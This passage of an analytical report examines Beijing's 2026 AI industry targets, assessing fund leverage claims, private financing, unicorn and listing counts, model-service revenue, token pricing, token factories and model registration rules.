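By the end of April 2026, the city's AI fund had approved 64 investments worth 6.46 billion yuan and paid out 4.61 billion, or 71 percent. 北京青年报 adds that the fund had "levered" more than 40 billion yuan of other capital. Leverage here is a simple ratio:

Leverage = other investors' money ÷ the fund's own money

That gives 8.7 yuan for every yuan paid out, or 6.2 for every yuan approved. Both figures depend heavily on what the fund counts as other investors' money. If it puts 100 million yuan into a round of 1 billion, its leverage is 9. If the company raises another 3 billion a year later and the fund counts that too, the fund's leverage rises to 39 without any further spending. The city has not explained which method it uses.

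Several public funds can also claim to have attracted the same money. ESWIN Computing, a Beijing chip designer, raised over 9 billion yuan in four rounds before it went public. Its backers included the second phase of China's national chip fund, state investors from Yizhuang and Beijing's Financial Street, and private firms such as IDG Capital, according to 证券时报网's *RISC-V第一股”登陆港交所，亦庄资本、合肥建投等基石认购约11.61亿港元* (2026). Each public investor could say it had attracted the rest of the money, even though some of it came from the other public investors.

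The AI fund's claim works out at about 625 million yuan of other capital per project. The average AI deal in Beijing in 2025 was worth only about 115 million yuan in total (28 billion yuan across 243 deals). Either the fund mostly joins unusually large rounds, or it counts money that companies raised later. If it mostly joins large rounds, many of its companies were probably already popular with investors.

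Leverage also ignores how much of the money would have come anyway. Nobody can observe that directly, but a few assumptions show how much it matters:

| Share of the 40 billion yuan that would have come anyway | Extra private money | Extra money per yuan the fund paid out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 billion | 8.7 |
| Half | 20 billion | 4.3 |
| Three-quarters | 10 billion | 2.2 |
| Nine-tenths | 4 billion | 0.9 |

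For the most popular model companies, nine-tenths may be too low, because investors were competing to get in. A public fund that joins such a round may take a place that a private investor wanted. Some companies attract investors through their products. For example, a large express-delivery company bought sorting robots from the Beijing firm 星动纪元 and then became a shareholder.

Public money probably matters more for a company like ESWIN, which lost over 1.5 billion yuan in each of the past three years and would have struggled to find enough patient private investors. The city could measure how much the fund adds by comparing the fund's 64 companies with similar ones it narrowly rejected, but there is no sign that it has done so.

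### What could count towards 200 billion yuan

In early 2025, a deputy head of Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology said the city's 15-year government investment funds totaled 100 billion yuan, with AI and robots among their priorities. China also has a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, which the industry ministry confirmed in November 2026, according to CCTV News.

Adding them up like this is generous, because the city's funds also support other industries and the national fund can invest anywhere in China. But the target is for funds that gather in Beijing, and the city has not said whether they must be new, invest only in AI or spend their money locally. If none of this is required, the city could meet the target by persuading a few large fund managers to register in Beijing. The target would be much harder to meet if only new money for Beijing's AI companies counted.

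Even 200 billion yuan is small compared with what Beijing's AI companies already raise, because the funds will spend it over many years. Spread evenly over 15 years, it comes to about 13 billion yuan a year. If the managers invested it all in the first five years, it would come to 40 billion a year. Beijing's AI companies raised 95 billion from all sources in the first half of 2026.

In October the city's planning commission said at a press conference that eight government investment funds had decided to invest in more than 100 companies in the first three quarters of 2026 and had drawn in over 420 billion yuan of other investment, 新京报 reports. There is no published method or list of companies to support the claim. The eight funds are probably the city's 100-billion-yuan programme, which covers several industries, so the claim is not about AI alone.

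The 420 billion yuan seems unlikely to be the direct result of those investments. It is about a tenth of Beijing's GDP for the same nine months, and up to 4 billion yuan per company. If the funds spent about 100 million yuan on each company, the average for the AI fund, they invested only about 10 billion, and their leverage was about 42 to one. The planners may have included the full cost of large projects such as chip factories, or counted everything since the funds began. Until they explain the figure, it is not good evidence of what public money achieved.

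### The jump in private financing

AI companies in Beijing raised 28 billion yuan in 2025, over 40 percent of the national total. In the first half of 2026 they raised more than 95 billion, or over 30 percent of the total, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). These shares imply that AI companies across China raised less than 70 billion yuan in 2025 and roughly 300 billion in the following six months, with funding growing faster in other cities than in Beijing.

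The two figures may not measure the same thing. The 2025 figure clearly refers to investment deals, while the 2026 figure is for "financing" and might also include sales of shares on the stock market. Those sales would not explain much of the jump, though, because three Beijing companies that listed in the first half of 2026, including Zhipu, raised a total of about 6.7 billion Hong Kong dollars, or a little under 6 billion yuan.

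The city has not named the deals behind the 95 billion yuan. Very large rounds must have made up much of the total, since reaching it would take more than 800 deals of 2025's average size. Moonshot AI is an obvious candidate for one of them. Its valuation rose from about 4.3 billion US dollars at the end of 2025 to more than 20 billion in May, according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, and it closed a funding round by early May.

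Moonshot's biggest known round probably came too late to be included in the first-half figure. 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面计划最早于本月内提交香港IPO申请* (2026) reported in early August that the company had raised 3.5 billion dollars at a valuation of 35 billion. The amount raised is about 24 billion yuan, nearly as much as all of Beijing's AI companies raised in 2025. By September Moonshot was seeking more money at a valuation of 50 billion dollars.

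Much of this money will go on computing. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its K3 model in July, because it needed its computing capacity for existing customers. 晚点LatePost points out that a model company's costs rise with its sales, unlike those of an ordinary software company, because every extra request takes computing power. Model companies may therefore need more investment as they grow.

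### Counting new unicorns

A company's valuation is calculated from the price investors pay for a small part of it. Moonshot's investors bought about 10 percent for 3.5 billion dollars, which values the company at about 35 billion, although nobody offered that much for all of it. New investors also often get the right to recover their money before other shareholders if the company is later sold at a low price. This makes their shares worth more than the founders', so applying the price to every share overstates the company's value.

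Beijing had 36 AI unicorns in February 2025 and about 40 in January 2026. 北京日报 still reported 40 in July. The total rose by about four in the year before the plan, while the target requires more than ten new unicorns a year.

The total number of unicorns is a poor way to check the target, because unicorns are private companies and those that go public are no longer counted. If 21 companies became unicorns and 11 existing ones went public, the city would meet both its unicorn and listing targets, but the total would rise only from 40 to 50. Companies also drop out when another firm buys them or their valuation falls.

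The July figure may be the January one repeated, as no official count of new AI unicorns seems to have appeared since January. There was enough money to create new ones. A company that becomes a unicorn by selling a tenth of its shares needs to raise about 680 million yuan, and 95 billion yuan would pay for about 140 such rounds. But companies that were already unicorns, such as Moonshot, probably took a large share of the money. Moonshot's value rose eightfold in little more than half a year, which did not change the number of unicorns.

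The city could settle which companies count as new unicorns by publishing a list with the date and size of the funding round that valued each one at more than 1 billion dollars. It should also say whether a company still counts if it passes that mark in 2026 and falls below it in 2027.

### Beijing's new listed companies

Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, three days after Beijing's city government announced its plan. At least three other Beijing companies that could be considered AI firms had followed by early December, and a fourth, SG Micro, added a Hong Kong listing to its existing one in Shenzhen. There may be more, as the city government has not published a list of such companies.

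| Company and business | Date and exchange | Money raised, in HK$ | Issue price, in HK$ | Later price, in HK$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, large models | 8 January, Hong Kong | About 4.3 billion | About 116 | 323.60 on 20 November |
| 中科闻歌 (Wenge), AI for business decisions | 26 June, Hong Kong | 0.9 billion | 60.70 | 111.70 at the first day's close |
| SG Micro, analogue chips | 26 June, Hong Kong | 4.5 billion | 85.20 | 125.30 at the first day's close |
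| 海光芯正, optical modules | 29 June, Hong Kong | 1.5 billion | About 114 | 165 at the first day's close |
| ESWIN Computing, chips | 9 October, Hong Kong | 2.5 billion | 1.55 | 1.535 at the first day's close |

Zhipu's November price comes from 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). 中国经济网 covers Wenge in *中科闻歌募9亿港元首日涨84% 近3年连亏累亏5.8亿元* (2026) and 海光芯正 in *海光芯正募15亿港元首日涨44.7% 连亏3年累亏2.3亿元* (2026). 中新经纬's *锣快不够用了，6只新股齐登港交所，最高上涨178%* (2026) gives the terms of SG Micro's sale.

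Only Zhipu and Wenge are clearly AI companies. 海光芯正 makes modules that turn electrical signals into light. Data centres need these modules to connect their servers, so the company benefits from the AI boom, but the modules contain no AI. ESWIN earns most of its money from chips for screens, including those in televisions, monitors and laptops. SG Micro has the weakest case, because it has been listed since 2017. Beijing's count after eleven months is therefore two by a strict definition, four by a looser one and five if second listings count.

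Second listings could matter again, since Zhipu planned in June to list in Shanghai as well. The city might then count it twice, though counting it once would make more sense. The city may already have included Zhipu in the plan's starting figure of nearly 60 listed AI companies. When the planning commission gave that figure, it also said that China's first listed large-model company came from Beijing, according to 中国城市报, and that description fits Zhipu. The commission's statement also suggests that the city has no objection to listings in Hong Kong.

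The plan cannot have contributed to Zhipu's listing, because a company needs many months to prepare its accounts, apply and find buyers for its shares. The firms that listed in June had probably also begun preparing before January. When officials set the target of more than ten listings, they could already see that some companies were preparing to list.

Moonshot is likely to be next. In September it applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong. In July it had told investors that it might list within six months, according to *月之暗面或最快6个月内完成港股上市* (李, 2026). At a rate of four listings in eleven months, Beijing would have about nine in two years. Moonshot and any companies missing from the table could easily bring the total above ten.

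新京报 lists among Beijing's achievements that the Beijing Stock Exchange gained 62 listed companies in the first three quarters of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. The exchange serves smaller companies from many industries across China, so this figure is not a count of AI companies or of companies based in Beijing.

Public funds also buy shares when companies list, which is when earlier public investors are supposed to be able to start selling. ESWIN sold 46 percent of its new shares to cornerstone investors, who agree before a listing to buy a fixed amount and usually have to hold it for some months. They included a fund of Yizhuang's E-Town Capital and the city of Hefei's state investment company. These public investors may have made the listing possible, but their purchases also make it weaker evidence of private demand.

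### Revenue and losses

The newly listed companies are growing, but most still lose money. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, about five times that of a year earlier. MiniMax, a Shanghai model developer that listed in the same week, had revenue of 117 million dollars, or 786 million yuan. Zhipu lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million, according to its prospectus. MiniMax lost about 465 million dollars that year, although part of that came from the accounting treatment of its investors' shares.

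The smaller companies are also losing money. Wenge lost 580 million yuan in three years. ESWIN's revenue rose from 1.75 billion yuan in 2023 to 2.43 billion in 2025, but it lost 1.52 billion that year. 海光芯正 comes closest to making a profit. It lost 230 million yuan in three years, and its annual revenue has passed 1.2 billion, according to 财新网's *光模块公司海光芯正港股上市首日涨44% 募资超半数用于扩产* (2026). It plans to spend more than half of the money it raised on expanding production.

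Zhipu's sales may have sped up a lot since June. 晚点LatePost reports that its ARR reached 1.6 billion dollars in August, but the company has not said how it defines ARR. The term could mean annual recurring revenue, which counts only regular income such as subscriptions, or an annual run rate, which projects recent revenue of every kind over a full year. If it is a run rate based on August, Zhipu's revenue that month was about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Its accounts for the second half will show whether that pace lasted.

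These sums are still small next to the one-trillion-yuan target. At its first-half pace, Zhipu would earn about 1.9 billion yuan a year, and ten such companies would supply less than 4 percent of the 550 billion that Beijing needs to add. Ten companies earning at Zhipu's August rate would supply about a fifth. Ten new listings will therefore contribute little to the one-trillion-yuan target unless the companies grow extremely fast afterwards.

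### What share prices reveal

Zhipu's share price has moved far more than anything known about its business:

| Date in 2026 | Price, in HK$ | Multiple of the issue price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January (issue price) | About 116 | 1 |
| 18 June | 2,094 | 18 |
| June peak | 2,980 | 26 |
| 11 September | 793 | 6.8 |
| 15 September | 668 | 5.7 |
| 20 November | 323.60 | 2.8 |

Zhipu's shares closed at 2,094 Hong Kong dollars on 18 June, according to 中金在线's *智谱飙升超26%收于2094港元创历史新高，市值突破9300亿港元* (2026). The June peak and September prices come from 香港商报's *智譜跌破配售價 港股大模型「雙雄」大跌不止* (2026). On 24 June the company was worth more than 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars, as 每日经济新闻's *港股智谱涨幅扩大至13%，总市值重回1万亿港元* (2026) reports. That is about 870 billion yuan, or more than 450 times its annual revenue at the first-half pace. By 20 November the share price was 89 percent below its peak but still nearly three times the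 issue price.

Zhipu used its high share price to raise more money. In September it sold new shares at 714 Hong Kong dollars, about 10 percent below the market price, and issued 20.14 billion yuan of interest-free bonds. Holders can exchange them for shares at 892.5 Hong Kong dollars, according to Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), Zhipu's monthly filing with the exchange. The bonds alone raised more than four times what the city's AI fund had paid out to companies by April.

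The bonds are due in 2027. If the share price stays well below 892.5 dollars, bondholders will want cash, and Zhipu will have to repay about 21 times its first-half revenue. Zhipu may still have much of the money, but presumably raised it to spend on computing and research. The same filing shows that 46 percent of Zhipu's shares are not listed, so some early investors cannot yet sell on the exchange. If a public fund owns such shares, it may have lost most of its June gains before it could reinvest them.

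Listings arguably reflect the market's mood more than the strength of Beijing's industry. About 84 companies went public in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to 港股IPO观察's *港交所的锣又不够用了！六股同日上市，单日募资近200亿港元* (2026). Their shares rose 61 percent on average on the first day. Members of the public applied for nearly 6,000 times as many Wenge shares as were on offer to them. Yet shares in a Xiamen car-park operator that markets itself as an AI parking company tripled on the day Wenge listed, the biggest gain that day.

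Such jumps do not help the companies much. Wenge sold 14.8 million shares at HK$60.70, and they closed at HK$111.70. Selling at the closing price would have raised another HK$757 million, nearly doubling the proceeds, but most of that gain went to the investors who bought shares in the offering.

Share prices also react to events that have little to do with Beijing. 香港商報 attributes part of September's fall to calls by three leading AI figures for slower development. Zhipu and MiniMax make competing products in different cities, but their shares tend to rise and fall together. 证券时报网's *港股智谱涨超12%* shows that both gained more than 20 percent on 27 November. On the morning of 4 December, MiniMax was up 48 percent and Zhipu 20 percent (每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026)).

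Listings still have some value as a measure because listed companies must publish audited accounts, which let outsiders check their sales. Unicorns don't have to do this. Listed companies can also raise more money quickly, which matters because Chinese model companies have much less to spend than their American rivals (环球网, *江苏提出目标:2027年人工智能产业规模迈过万亿元大关*, 2026). The revenue these companies report in 2027 will be a better measure of Beijing's industry than the number of listings.

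The main risk to both company targets is that investors stop buying new shares before 2028. Companies would then postpone their listings, and private funds that could not sell their older stakes would have less money for new ones, so fewer companies would become unicorns. The city's 15-year funds would be most useful then, because they could keep investing when private investors had stopped. In a boom like that of 2026, they mostly add to money that is already available.

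## Model services, AI agents and applications as sources of revenue

To reach one trillion yuan in 2027, Beijing's AI companies would have to sell about 550 billion yuan more a year than in 2025. That is roughly 390 yuan for every person in China, though part of it would be sales between AI companies. Much of the increase could come from chips and computing, but companies also have to turn that computing into products people will buy. The most likely products are chatbots, generated video and AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. Chinese revenue from selling access to models was almost ten times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, but it is still so small that it will probably provide only a minor part of the increase Beijing needs by 2027.

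### How model companies earn money

ByteDance launched an office assistant called Doubao Work on 25 August. By 18 November it had 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers, according to 吕 (2026), in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. Subscribers pay a fixed fee for a certain amount of use. The service also offers models from other companies, such as Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, and each model uses up a customer's allowance at its own rate.

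Free products need another source of income, such as advertising or commissions. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 382 million monthly users, Beijing Youth Daily reports. But in the first half of 2026 the app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to a LatePost report cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is less than 2 yuan a year for each of its more than 200 million daily users. If a tenth of the monthly users paid 20 yuan a month, ByteDance would earn about 9 billion yuan a year, under 2 percent of what Beijing needs.

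Companies that build a model into their own products usually pay by the token, with a lower price for the text they send (input) than for the text the model writes (output). ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro, released in June, costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Input is cheaper because the chips can process many input tokens at once but have to produce output tokens one at a time. The input price falls to 1.2 yuan if the service has recently processed the same input and cached the results.

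Caching greatly affects the cost of running agents, which may send their whole history back to the model at every step. 张 reports in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线* that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, puts the average cost of coding and agent work on Doubao 2.1 Pro at 1.96 yuan per million tokens. A mix of 89 percent cached input, 10 percent new input and 1 percent output would give about that average.

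The fourth way to earn money is to install a model on a customer's own computers. Banks, hospitals and government offices often want this because it keeps their data on site. Such installations brought in more than four-fifths of Zhipu's revenue in 2024, according to its prospectus. They can be lucrative, but each one takes engineers' time, so sales cannot grow as quickly as those of an online service.

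City departments are potential customers too. The 2024 "AI+" plan, in CSET's translation, put the Beijing High People's Court in charge of a model for judicial work. It also called for AI assistants for officials and a platform for checking online text, images and video, under the city's internet regulator and police.

### What Doubao's 180 trillion tokens are worth

ByteDance's Doubao models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and more than 180 trillion in June 2026, according to 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. City officials like to quote the second number. Its value depends on how many of the tokens anyone pays for:

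Revenue = tokens × share billed × price per token

Volcano's 1.96 yuan per million tokens is a reasonable low price. A higher one is 3.7 yuan, the average for China's paid model services in the first half of 2026. *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*, a contributor article in 钛媒体, calculates that average from IDC's estimates of 10.63 billion yuan in revenue and 2,857.9 trillion tokens.

ByteDance does not publish the share of tokens it bills, but IDC's figures allow a rough estimate. Doubao's daily volume passed 120 trillion around the start of April. If that was also its average for the half-year, Doubao processed about 21,700 trillion tokens in total. All of China's paid services together sold only 13 percent as many. Volcano had 49.5 percent of the tokens sold on China's public clouds in 2025, 证券时报 reports, and if it kept that share, it billed customers for about 6.5 percent of Doubao's tokens. At June's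 volume, a year's revenue would be:

| Share of tokens billed | At 1.96 yuan per million | At 3.7 yuan per million |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 percent (best estimate) | 8 billion yuan | 16 billion yuan |
| 13 percent (if Volcano had sold every paid token in China) | 17 billion yuan | 32 billion yuan |
| All | 129 billion yuan | 243 billion yuan |

The best estimate is 1.5 to 3 percent of the 550 billion yuan that Beijing needs to add. Even if ByteDance could charge the average market price for every token, the revenue would cover less than half of that amount. Most of Doubao's tokens presumably go to ByteDance's own products, including the free chatbot. These tokens may bring in customers later, but for now they cost far more than they earn.

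The estimate fits what is known about Volcano's sales. According to IDC, the company has 45.1 percent of the market by revenue, or about 4.8 billion yuan in six months. DoNews gave a higher figure in a July headline, which put the annualised revenue of ByteDance's whole large-model business at 4 billion US dollars, or about 27 billion yuan. That figure probably includes subscriptions and other products besides tokens.

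Large token counts can make customers seem to spend more than they do. More than 200 companies have each used over a trillion Doubao tokens, double the number of companies at the end of 2025. At the two prices in the table, a trillion tokens costs only about 2 to 4 million yuan, perhaps what a few good engineers cost per year.

### What Beijing companies have disclosed

Few Beijing companies publish separate revenue for their models. The available figures overlap in places and come from company accounts, market researchers and press reports:

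| Company or product | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine, model services | About 1.5 billion yuan in 2025 | Press report |
| Volcano Engine, model services | About 4.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 | IDC's market share |
| Kling, the video model of the Beijing company Kuaishou | Over 1.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 | Company accounts |
| Zhipu, all products | 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026 | Company accounts |
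| Doubao Work, business customers | Over 2 billion yuan, annualised, in November | Company announcement |

Volcano, Kling and Zhipu together earned about 7.3 billion yuan in the first half. At that pace they would earn less than 15 billion in a year, or under 3 percent of the missing 550 billion. The total would still be small with Moonshot included.

Paid model services across China earned only about 1.4 percent of the 750 billion yuan that the industry ministry estimates for the core AI industry in the same six months. Companies evidently earn much more from the equipment and services around models. The 钛媒体 contributor estimates that Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou, earned about eight times as much from all its AI-related products, including computing, as from model services. If Beijing reaches its target, hardware and computing will probably supply most of the new revenue.

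The growth rate is the main reason for optimism. If revenue from China's paid model services grew tenfold again by the first half of 2027, it would reach about 105 billion yuan for those six months. Volcano and Zhipu already have about half of this market, and half of the new total would bring Beijing more than 100 billion yuan a year, nearly a fifth of the gap. But tenfold growth is much harder from a larger base, and IDC already considers coding, one of the first big uses, close to saturation.

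### Video and the companies that pay for it

An AI model can bring in revenue quickly once it is good enough for professional work. One example is Volcano's video generator, Seedance 2.0, which came out in February 2026 and was earning more than 1 billion yuan a month within about three months. According to 王 in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*, its biggest customers were makers of short dramas, which Chinese viewers watch in brief episodes on their phones.

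A short drama can cost from several hundred thousand to more than a million yuan to film traditionally. Producers now use AI to generate scenery, complicated transitions and distant shots in which nobody will notice imperfect lip movements. They save on locations, travel and crew, and can do several days' filming in a few hours. A 15-second Seedance clip uses about 309,000 tokens and costs about 14 yuan, at 46 yuan per million tokens.

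Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, told 36氪 that Seedance 2.0 is used more than twice as much on working days as at weekends, whereas earlier video models were used more at weekends. He takes this as evidence that customers use Seedance for work (*专访火山引擎谭待*, 2026).

Video probably makes up only 3 to 4 percent of the tokens that Chinese companies sell, but it brings in about a third of the revenue. Volcano depends heavily on video. The contributor estimates that about 89 percent of the company's model revenue comes from products other than language models. The short-drama business is much too small to fill a gap of 550 billion yuan, so Volcano will also need customers in film, advertising and manufacturing.

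Supply may limit sales too. Soon after the launch, one games company complained that it often had to wait more than three hours for a video, even with a membership costing 499 yuan a month. Professional customers also care about failed attempts, because a usable clip that takes three tries costs about 43 yuan.

### Price wars and free models

Volcano helped start China's price war in 2024. It launched Doubao that May at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. Tan now says models were not worth more at the time because they could do little more than chat. Doubao 2.1 Pro's input price is more than seven times as high, because companies will pay for a model that can write working software.

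Average prices have also risen, from about 2 yuan per million tokens in the first half of 2025 to 3.7 yuan a year later. The contributor attributes much of the increase to expensive video and says the price war in text continues. Based on the figures, that price war seems fairly mild. Language models earned about 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Even if they used nearly all the tokens that did not go to video, their average price was about 1.8 yuan per million, only slightly below the average for all kinds of model a year earlier.

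Free models put more lasting pressure on prices. Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu in Beijing and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose a model costs 1 yuan per million tokens to run, and its developer charges 3 yuan to help pay for research. A cloud company that downloads the model can charge 1.50 yuan and still make a profit, because it did not pay for the research. The developer then has to cut its price or offer something extra, such as faster service or a newer version.

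Beijing's action plan encourages open-source releases, which may reduce the revenue developers earn from their models, even though the plan also aims to increase revenue. But the target covers the whole industry. If a free model lets a hundred small companies sell new products, their combined revenue may exceed what the developer gives up.

Cheaper models also increase use. A company whose customers use five times as many tokens can cut its price by up to 80 percent without losing revenue. The number of tokens sold in China was 5.3 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Tan expects the new work created by models and agents to become 10 or 20 times as large as traditional cloud computing. He has an interest in saying so, but the fast growth in volume and revenue supports his forecast so far.

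In the same figures, revenue rose almost tenfold because volume rose more than fivefold while the average price nearly doubled, so low prices alone don't explain the growth. Customers spent more mainly because models had become useful for video, coding and agents. Beijing's companies therefore need better models at least as much as cheaper ones.

### The distillation dispute

American officials say Chinese companies can offer good models at low prices because they copy American ones. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than discovering everything independently, so the developer has less research spending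 to recover from customers.

In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report from November. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing products, so a Chinese company that did this would have broken its contract.

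It is unclear how much Chinese companies gained from distilling American models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for their progress, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If American companies block distillation, Chinese developers may have to spend more on research. The accusation could also put off some foreign customers, though free open-weight models will probably remain attractive in poorer countries.

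### What the city did for agents and tokens in 2026

Beijing's July measures on AI agents are the first policy of this kind from any Chinese province-level government, according to 新京报. They have four parts:

- Technology: better general models and research on the "harness", the software that connects a model to tools, files and memory.
- Applications: products designed around agents from the start, and agents built into phones and other devices.
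- Industry: support for one-person companies and for new ways of charging customers.
- Ecosystem: open-source communities, help with selling abroad and support for token factories.

New ways of charging include selling tokens, the use of an agent, or results. A video producer buying results, for example, would pay only for clips it could use. Customers may well pay more for a finished job than for tokens, but if the agent fails, the supplier earns nothing and bears the cost of the attempt.

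On 18 September, the city followed with a 2026–2028 action plan for the "token economy". The plan's ten measures include token factories, quality tests and platforms that send each request to a suitable model, Xinhua reports. The city also wants banks to offer medium- and long-term loans for computing projects, and it plans to retrain software engineers to run models efficiently, according to 财经网's *北京制定专项行动方案发展词元经济* (2026). Beijing companies are to offer foreign customers, mainly in emerging markets, packages of open-source models, agents, developer tools and computing.

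Some of this addresses a real problem. Chen Guangming of the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology says in 北京日报's *北京首发词元经济专项行动方案* (2026) that the same model can give much worse answers through one supplier than through another. Chen also says that some tokens are wasted, and that people pay too much attention to how many tokens a model uses and too little to how intelligent it is. Independent tests could help customers choose, while the government leaves prices to the market.

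The bureau expects the whole token economy, from electricity to applications, to exceed one trillion yuan by 2030. This forecast overlaps with the target for the core AI industry but is separate from it.

### The Beijing No. 1 token factory

A token factory runs AI models and sells their output, rather than renting out computing cards as a computing centre does. Beijing's first token factory opened in Yizhuang on 10 June. The IT company iSoftStone built it with a first-phase capacity of 1.4 trillion tokens a day, according to 京报网's *北京首家词元工厂正式投用！* (2026). The factory responds to half of all tasks within 6 seconds and to 90% within 10 seconds.

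At full capacity and the two Doubao prices used above, the factory would earn 1 to 1.9 billion yuan a year. Even at the higher price, Beijing would need about 300 such factories to add 550 billion yuan. The long-term goal of 10 trillion tokens a day would bring in 7 to 14 billion yuan a year. There are no public figures for actual sales. The headline of 北京日报's *北京首座词元工厂日产1.4万亿词元* (2026) gives 1.4 trillion tokens as daily production, but the article calls it capacity.

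Factories can lower their costs by getting more from the same chips. 京报网 reports that the Beijing company 趋境科技 sells software for this and describes its job as getting two million tokens instead of one million from the same computing power. A factory that doubled its output this way would halve its hardware cost per token. But if its competitors did the same, customers would probably get most of the benefit through lower prices.

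Yizhuang also subsidizes customers, setting aside 100 million yuan a year each for computing, model and data vouchers. By late June it had paid out more than 126 million yuan under its AI policy. Vouchers can help a small company try a model, but 300 million yuan a year is about 0.05 percent of the gap.

The city planned to write its grading system for token factories in the fourth quarter. The system will measure the number of models a factory supports, its speed, use of caching and energy efficiency. Factories that lead the industry are to receive support. The city will also make it easier for a factory to get land, network connections and an energy allowance, which may be worth more than a cash grant in Beijing.

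City officials also say that Beijing produces more than half of China's AI tokens. Zhang Jinrui of the economy bureau made the claim in September, citing Doubao's 180 trillion tokens a day, and Sun (孙) and Zhang (张) repeated it in October. Zhang Jinrui probably counted tokens by where the model company is based, because Beijing has too little computing capacity to produce that many. Beijing companies seem to earn about half of the revenue from paid model services, and this share is more relevant to the trillion-yuan target.

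### The hundred benchmark applications

The action plan also calls for more than 100 benchmark AI applications, or showcase projects. The city does not appear to have published a list, a budget or rules for choosing them. The best guide to what these might be is the 2024 plan, which had five benchmark projects, in robotics, education, health care, culture and transport. The health project was a "Beijing Doctor" platform to direct patients to the right department, answer questions online and draft prescriptions.

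There were also ten pilot fields, including finance, scientific research and the power grid. The city would choose one team for each benchmark project and up to three for each pilot field. At the plan's limit of 50 million yuan each, the maximum of 35 teams would have received 1.75 billion yuan in total. A hundred new projects on the same terms would cost the city at most 5 billion yuan. Companies with smaller commercial projects could get vouchers to pay for using, adapting or installing a model.

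The earlier plan also set targets of 100 industry models and 1,000 success stories, but there seems to be no public count of either. Companies appear to have built many industry models, judging by the number of models registered in Beijing, but that number includes general models, and registration does not require a model to be excellent.

The new target of 100 benchmark projects could be much more or much less ambitious than the old one, depending on whether the city means large projects with their own funding or any convincing example. One hundred would be 20 times the number of benchmark projects in the 2024 plan, but only a tenth of its 1,000 success stories.

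Other city programmes could supply many of the hundred benchmark applications. The token plan opens factories, laboratories, drug companies and schools to trials of agents, specifically to create such applications. A separate plan for industry aims for 100 high-quality industrial agents and 50 suppliers by 2028, according to 中国电子报's *北京推动人工智能赋能工业互联网高质量发展* (2026). Manufacturers are to open their design, production, quality control and sales departments to AI suppliers, and the city will regularly publish lists of these opportunities. If the city counted industrial agents as benchmark applications, they could meet most of the target by themselves.

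The city can almost certainly name 100 good projects by early 2028. They will not add much revenue directly, since each would have to earn 5.5 billion yuan a year to fill the gap. Their value is in showing other customers what works. The best test of this is whether organisations keep paying after the subsidies end, which officials could easily record when they check the projects they have funded.

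### Registration and the safety action

Companies need government approval before they can sell many of these products to the public. Under national rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Companies that use a model only internally are exempt. Developers in Beijing had registered 319 models by 24 September 2026.

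The assessment mainly concerns what a model was trained on and what it says. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 gives the basic tests:

| What the company checks | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| A random sample of at least 4,000 pieces of training data, read by people | 96 percent acceptable |
| Answers to at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank | 90 percent acceptable |
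| Questions the model should refuse | It refuses at least 95 percent |
| Harmless questions | It refuses no more than 5 percent |

The document lists 31 risks, including discrimination, stolen business secrets, violations of privacy, and political content such as calls to overthrow the state. The last test prevents a developer from passing just by making the model refuse everything. A model can still pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions, so registration does not guarantee that it is safe.

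These tests suit chatbots better than agents, because an agent can delete the wrong files or pay the wrong supplier without writing a forbidden sentence. Public summaries of the January action plan do not explain what its safety and governance work adds to registration.

Under the city's industrial plan, each industrial agent is to have a digital identity, so that a factory can verify which agent is acting and trace what it did. The city also supports firewalls and audits designed for agents, and encourages companies to try insurance against cyberattacks. Yizhuang is preparing a supervised trial in which agents make payments themselves. These measures could help sales, because a manufacturer is unlikely to let an agent control its machines if nobody can find out afterwards what went wrong.

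Safety work can delay revenue. Volcano opened Seedance 2.0 to other companies' software in April, at least two months after the model became popular, and Tan says his team spent that time mainly on copyright protection. Volcano probably lost some early sales because of the delay, but film studios and advertisers would be reluctant to rely on a model that might expose them to lawsuits.

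## Training data, robots and AI for scientific research

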